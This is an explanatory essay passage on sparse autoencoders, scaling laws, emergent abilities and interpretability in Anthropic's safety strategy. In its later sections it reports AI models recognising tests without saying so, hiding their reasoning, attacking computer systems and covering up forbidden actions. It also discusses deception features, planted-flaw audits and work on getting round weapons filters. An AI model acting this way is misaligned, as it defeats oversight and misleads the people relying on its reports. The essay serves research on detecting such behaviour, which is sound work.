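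The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total activation, with $\lambda = 5$, which drives most features to zero on any given token. Without it, the SAE could spread each vector over thousands of features that mean nothing individually. The penalty multiplies each activation by $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

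The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. If only one feature is present, with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of $a$, the SAE minimizes $(a-f)^2 + 5f$, where $f$ is its estimate of that strength. The minimum is at $f = a - 2.5$, or at zero if $a$ is below 2.5. Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

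### Carrying over the scaling-law method

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so researchers with a fixed compute budget must trade one off against the other, much as they trade off a language model's size against its training data. Henighan and his colleagues first worked out how to use scaling laws for this choice on a four-layer transformer, and described the method in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

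For Sonnet, the team trained SAEs with many combinations of dictionary size and training length, keeping the other settings fixed, and picked the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best number of features and the best number of training steps both rose as power laws, with the number of features rising somewhat faster. The team then varied the learning rate at several of these best combinations, found that the best rate fell as another power law, and extrapolated it to the larger runs. For the largest SAE, the team used the fits to set the number of training steps and to narrow the learning rate to a small range, which they searched directly.

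This method is similar to that of the 2020 language measurements, where poorly tuned training settings distorted the exponents. The SAE sweep used a fixed learning rate, so its estimate of the best split between features and training steps could also be inaccurate. Henighan and his co-authors warned in April that tuning the settings jointly might change the trends.

The team trained three SAEs:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive, approximately |
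|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. In all three SAEs, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many are alive. Better training can prevent most of these dead features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead by the same test. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ most active features, and added a loss term that trains dead features on what the other features fail to reconstruct.

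### Which concepts get a feature

One of Sonnet's features responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming errors but not to typos in English prose. Larger SAEs had more specific features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

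Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name streets in many of them, but the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To study what determines whether a concept gets a feature, the team took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They compared how often each name appeared in the training text with whether each SAE had a feature for it. In all three SAEs, the chance of having a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. So with 12 million alive features, a concept usually gets its own feature if it appears more than about once in 12 million tokens.

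By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive features, some 80 times as many. The SAE may also need a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, as Jermyn found for the toy network. If so, training data would also have to grow 80-fold. Compute is proportional to dictionary size times training data, so it would rise by a factor of about $80^2 = 6{,}400$, a rough estimate from the rule that doesn't appear in the paper. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for their GPT-4 SAEs to converge grew only as the 0.65 power of dictionary size, which would reduce the factor to about 1,400, but they note that this trend can't continue forever.

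Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Extracting all of them, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did. However, an SAE can sometimes represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Without a New York City feature, for example, it could still represent the city by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state".

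### Changing behavior with features

To test whether features influence the model, the team used steering, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while Sonnet runs. They left the part of the activations that the SAE couldn't reconstruct unchanged. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Raising the programming-error feature made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. When they lowered it below zero on faulty code, Sonnet gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

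These are selected examples, but they show that some features affect behavior as their descriptions suggest. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. The team also found features for deception, power-seeking and flattery, but cautioned that these are unsurprising in a model trained on many stories about such behavior.

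### The loss is only a proxy

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, which is its purpose. An SAE's loss is less closely tied to its purpose. Researchers want the dictionary of features it learns, not the reconstructed activations, because they already have the originals.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to choose an SAE's size and training time by the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. A larger dictionary makes reconstruction easier whether or not its features mean anything. An SAE with infinitely many features could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature, but the features would explain nothing.

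Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is a proxy and that it's unclear whether their scaling laws capture what they fundamentally care about. In the April note, Henighan and his co-authors warned that the link between loss and usefulness "may break down at sufficient scale". The team had already seen a different sparsity penalty improve the measurements but make the features harder to interpret.

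Some evidence supports using loss as a proxy for dictionary quality. The team found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable features. When Claude 3 Opus explained 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used its explanations to predict activations, it did significantly better on the features. Gao and colleagues checked whether SAEs contained features for 61 known classification tasks, whether simple text patterns could explain the features, and whether each feature affected only a few outputs. Larger dictionaries generally did better. Lower loss and better features went together over the range these teams tested, but that doesn't establish that the split with the lowest loss gives the most interpretable dictionary.

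Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On an older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations, the same SAE scored 98.2%.

### The error that larger dictionaries leave

Gao and colleagues' scaling laws fit their SAEs substantially better with an irreducible loss term, like the one in Henighan and colleagues' 2020 work. This term can't simply be interpreted as the entropy of the data, because the encoder receives the same vector that the decoder has to reproduce. The published fit for GPT-4 implies that SAEs with 32 active features per token would leave about 20% of the variance unexplained, however large their dictionaries. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise or some structure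 that SAEs don't capture.

Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of structure in SAE error. In Google's Gemma models, a linear function of the original activations predicted a large share of the error, and a small SAE's errors predicted how badly a large one would do on a given token. Large and small SAEs therefore seem to reconstruct many of the same tokens poorly. If missing rare concepts were the main cause, a larger dictionary should fix many of those tokens.

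A larger dictionary may also have learned less than its lower loss suggests. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, consider concepts that take more than one direction to represent. The orientation of a line, for example, varies continuously around a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering that circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc, without finding any new concepts.

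In their model, the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and spending $n$ features on a concept reduces its error to $n^{-\beta}$. The best allocation gives every concept the same benefit from one more feature, which means that

$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, most of the features go to common concepts, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In a related simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

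Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also let the points on their toy shapes vary in distance from the center, extra features soon stopped improving the SAEs. If real activations vary in the same way, the problem may never arise. The frequency rule for Sonnet shows that larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts, but it doesn't show how many of their features subdivide common ones.

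### Are the features useful?

The results most damaging to SAEs came from practical tests. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the ones used for training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are classifiers that learn a single direction for one concept from labeled examples and take very little compute to train. In 2025 the team announced that it was making fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

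In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built on SAE features with simple alternatives and found that the SAE probes had no consistent advantage, even under difficult conditions. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Templeton and colleagues had identified the same weakness in their own scaling laws.

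One reply is that probes only find what researchers already know to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, it responded that it had, although a transformer can't do this. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and increasing its activation made Sonnet reveal the word and say that it couldn't forget it. The team hadn't expected that feature to matter. They also built probes from the same few examples they had used to find features, and most of these probes failed to steer the model.

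This reply has some merit, but Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a few exploratory uses, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods then did about as well. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks, but for detecting a known concept with enough labeled examples, the evidence favors probes.

Henighan has also addressed a more basic doubt about whether the superposition hypothesis, the theory behind SAEs, is true. In a note under his name alone in the April 2024 updates, he compared it to caloric theory, which treated heat as a massless fluid. Caloric theory was wrong, but Sadi Carnot used it to develop the principle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan wrote that the superposition hypothesis may very well be disproven one day but could still be "correct enough" to produce practical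 safety benefits.

### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists concepts but doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, including Henighan, addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* in March 2025. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing their activations. Substituting it for those layers gives a replacement model built from interpretable features. The team then traced which features influence each other and the output for a given prompt, producing an attribution graph.

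In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Circuit tracing may also not need a learned dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and traced circuits with neurons directly. This weakens one argument for SAEs, although people can't necessarily understand a sparse description.

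An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. A general account of the model would have to come from the weights that connect features in every context, and superposition makes these weights misleading. Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream along direction $u$, and a later one reads along direction $v$. The strength of their connection is $u \cdot v$. Because so many features share the same dimensions, this number is rarely zero, even for unrelated features. Researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

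*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured these connections in a trained one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection exists only because the model represents so much in 256 dimensions, and other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

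The model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. Turner and colleagues removed the 70% with the least effect on the output, and the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. That still leaves around 100 million weights, over 30 times the model's parameter count. Roughly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average, so a better way of identifying interference wouldn't shrink the total much. They suspect progress will depend on finding better units than the current features.

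## Predictability and interpretability in Anthropic's safety strategy

Scaling laws forecast a model's average loss, but a developer also needs to know what a new model will be able to do and whether it will do harm. This is partly why Anthropic is pursuing a complete account of how large models work, though researchers are still far from one.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) described this gap two years after the first of the scaling-law papers. The paper credits Henighan as a core infrastructure contributor, and he describes it on his homepage as Anthropic's first paper on societal impacts.

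Any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so the model's ability at that task can change abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict from day to day than the seasonal average. They took three examples from published results:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
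| MMLU exam questions, where guessing gives 25% (Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion | 60% at 280 billion |
| Share of generated programs that solve a problem (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

The third jump is modest, although the Google models had improved very little over the previous two orders of magnitude in size.

Developers can also miss a model's abilities and biases because nobody tests for them and the loss curve doesn't show them. To demonstrate this, the team had language models predict whether a defendant will reoffend, a task they think no one should give to a language model. They used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which included scores from a risk-assessment algorithm called COMPAS. The largest language model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Both were biased. Among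 people who did not reoffend, the language model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white defendants when the prompt mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it didn't. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

Some harms grow gradually. The toxicity of the text that the models generated rose smoothly with their size, even as their loss improved.

Ganguli and colleagues also expected predictability to lead more organizations to build large models, because a company that can calculate in advance how much better a larger model will perform takes less risk in paying for it. They expected these organizations to have strong motives to deploy the models even though they could not foresee what the models would do.

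They therefore recommended that governments give academics far more computing power, noting that training a model like GPT-3 cost one to ten million dollars while the Large Hadron Collider cost five billion. They also called for better evaluation tools, new forms of oversight including regulation, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave before its release. Finally, they recommended studying the jumps themselves. In their experience, jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but weren't especially rare, and nobody knew why they occurred or whether any signs preceded them. They suggested mechanistic interpretability as one way to find out.

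### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict the ability.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, so that it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^3$. If $p$ rises from 0.20 to 0.43 to 0.93, exact-match accuracy rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. Those are close to GPT-3's scores in the table, yet digit by digit such a model would have improved fairly steadily. (The values of $p$ are chosen to illustrate the point and are not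 measurements of GPT-3.)

A pass mark has the same effect. In the example that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, a model's underlying score grows slowly with its scale $s$, as $z = a\log s + b$. A test that reports only whether $z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ will jump from 0 to 1 at

$$s = e^{(\tau-b)/a}$$

although nothing special happens inside the model at that scale.

The jumps can still be dangerous. Someone who uses a model to attack a computer system needs every step to work, so all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure danger. But if a smoother score improves first, developers can watch that score and prepare.

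The dispute has since moved toward a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, accepts that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps. But researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in a model's internal representations during a single training run. The review leaves open which changes in behavior reflect a change in mechanism. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. An average over many runs can then look gradual even though the change within a run is abrupt.

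The most direct evidence for real jumps in ability comes from interpretability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces them to attention heads that suddenly learn which earlier tokens to attend to, as induction heads do. When the researchers patched a handful of heads, overwriting part of the model's internal computation, the model showed an ability it had not yet acquired by itself. Their results support an earlier proposal that language models learn many separate skills, each abruptly. Thousands of small drops in loss at different times would add up to a smooth curve, so scaling laws and sudden abilities could have the same cause. On this account, larger models do better because they acquire the skills sooner on average.

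*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes turning this into a warning system. If certain classes of abilities tend to appear at a known loss, developers could prepare tests before training reaches it. But if chance partly determines when a model learns a skill, a loss threshold can only give the probability that the model has learned it. Developers would still need a way to check the particular model they are training.

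### How Anthropic used each half

Anthropic's March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* begins by predicting rapid progress, because larger models had kept improving and developers could keep adding compute. The company thought effects on the scale of the industrial revolution might arrive within a decade. It didn't claim to know how hard it would be to make such systems safe, so it spread its research over several approaches, some suited to a world where safety is fairly easy and others to one where it is very hard. One approach was interpretability, which the company hoped might eventually allow something like a code review of a model.

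In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation. It also committed to testing every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can add abilities to an existing model.

GPT-3's arithmetic shows how such a rule would help. The model that scored 80% is about 13 times larger than the one that scored 8%, and OpenAI trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 13 times as much compute. Testing at every fourfold increase in compute would have put one test between them. Such testing limits how far an ability can develop unnoticed, but only if the testers think to test for that ability, and the COMPAS experiment shows how easily they could overlook it.

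Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the hundreds of outside participants in the company's bug bounty program. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, and reported completing it in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters. Unlike the 2023 rule, which depended on the amount of compute, progress toward this goal depends on the quality of a defense.

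### Interpretability as a test set for safety

Machine-learning researchers judge a model on a test set of examples it never saw in training, because good results on the training examples may only show that it memorized them. Safety training has a similar weakness, since an honest model and one that is honest only when someone might be checking can give identical answers in training. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares testing for deceit by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them.

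In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability could be a "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will be safe in use. It would examine the computations behind the model's behavior, which safety training doesn't directly adjust to look safe. This implies that developers shouldn't train against the test. If they train a model until its features for deception stop activating, those features no longer provide an independent test, because the model may have learned to deceive in a way that they miss.

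The method also depends on features keeping their meaning in unfamiliar situations. If a feature tracks deception in ordinary web text but not in the plans of an AI agent, its inactivity in the agent is not evidence that the agent is honest. Templeton and colleagues were optimistic because features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to images, and because some features responded to both concrete and abstract forms of a concept, such as computer code with a security vulnerability and a general discussion of security vulnerabilities.

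The SAE was trained on text, so images were new to it, but Sonnet itself could process them. Neither observation involves a model with an incentive to hide something. Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful intent are less encouraging, since SAEs did worse than simple probes on prompts unlike those in training.

Templeton and colleagues also warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. To conclude that a model is deceptive, researchers would have to show that the feature is active while the model deceives someone and that it contributes to the deception.

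### From a complete account to practical tools

In Anthropic's January 2024 updates, Henighan signed a short note on the interpretability team's priorities with Olah, Shan Carter, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson. They planned to widen their research because the team had grown and because dictionary learning had worked on a small model. The same issue describes a search for safety-relevant features in an eight-layer transformer. The researchers found features for violence, conflicts between people and strong negative emotions, and compared their descriptions to a biologist's field notes.

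Amodei's essay set a much more ambitious target, the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that let users get around safety training, and other faults. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei worried that five to ten years would be too slow, since he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

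As a sign of progress, he cited an experiment in which one group at Anthropic secretly gave a model a flaw and other groups tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Only about 12 million of the features were alive, so by his estimate the team had found about 1% of the concepts.

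Anthropic has since made interpretability part of how it assesses models before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that the company used on Claude Opus 4.6. The tool consists of two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation vector in ordinary language and the other trained to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the vector.

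During the audit of Opus 4.6, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the test results don't carry over to real use. Reading the model's answers would not have revealed the problem, so this is a good example of what Templeton and colleagues had hoped for.

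The descriptions need independent confirmation, however. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the activation without describing it faithfully. SAEs had a similar problem, since a lower loss didn't guarantee meaningful features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the agents did better with it than with the alternatives.

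In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that full reverse-engineering was no longer the team's main focus. Over the previous year, the team had turned toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

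One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can catch less by reading it. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone needs to find out why. In April 2025, Amodei could still write that there was no solid evidence of deception in truly real-world situations. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and changes behavior only in narrow contexts, which supports the original case for a separate test.

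Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended measuring progress on tasks with testable results that stand in for important safety problems. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still work on reverse-engineering.

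### Can a partial scan show that a model is safe?

The same survey lists several critiques, including Nanda's 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to become reliable enough to rule out deception in very capable systems, and that interpretability should be one of several layers of defense. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Lindsey and Batson from Anthropic helped write, also lists monitoring and auditing models among the field's unsolved problems.

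Partial coverage is the main difficulty. The Sonnet dictionary usually lacked features for rare concepts, and a plan to deceive the model's developers could easily be one of them. Even if a deception feature in the dictionary is inactive, the model might still be planning a kind of deception that the dictionary has no feature for.

Amodei's reply is that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it more likely that developers will find a problem. A simple calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a scan detects a fraction $d$ of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance is

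$$\frac{0.1(1-d)}{0.1(1-d)+0.9}$$

With $d = 0.5$ it falls to about 5%, and with $d = 0.95$ to about 0.6%. Even a mediocre scan is therefore useful. But whether it justifies releasing a dangerous model depends on $d$, and nobody knows $d$ for deception that arises by itself. Experiments with planted flaws can estimate $d$ only for flaws that researchers know how to plant.

Henighan's published argument is narrower. In his note on caloric theory, he argues that a wrong theory of features can still have practical safety benefits. The note doesn't address whether those benefits will come in time, and Amodei's 2027 goal is the company's, not Henighan's.

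The work may come too late even if the methods are sound. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) considers most current models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, tools tested only on today's models have not been tested on the cases that matter most. The team's turn toward immediate problems lets researchers try the tools on more real failures, but it leaves less effort for the complete account that could have covered failures nobody has thought of.

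### Does the strategy speed up what it guards against?

Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the scaling half of the strategy in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that the company produces very good models and that this is "not entirely a good thing". He thinks its approach suits a world where the problems are hard but careful work can solve them, and that the prospects for everyone are grim if the problems are much harder than that. The criticism also applies to Henighan's early research, because Ganguli and colleagues, including Henighan, wrote that predictable scaling drives rapid development.

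Anthropic answers in *Core Views* that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that the company holds back some findings that would speed up progress. The Sonnet paper is an example of both, since Templeton and colleagues studied a model in commercial use and left out its size and the units on some graphs for safety and competitive reasons. Amodei adds that nobody can stop the technology's progress, but people can influence the order in which things happen. He also supports restricting chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability another year or two to mature.

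The first part of this answer is stronger for the Sonnet work than for the field as a whole, because academics can now study capable open models. The second part doesn't cover the 2020 scaling laws, which Henighan and his colleagues published in full while at OpenAI. It is hard to establish how much those papers sped up progress. Researchers at Baidu had reported in 2017 that larger models improve predictably, so others might well have worked out the details. But Ganguli and colleagues documented a spike in announcements of similar models about a year after GPT-3, from companies in China, Israel, South Korea and the United States.
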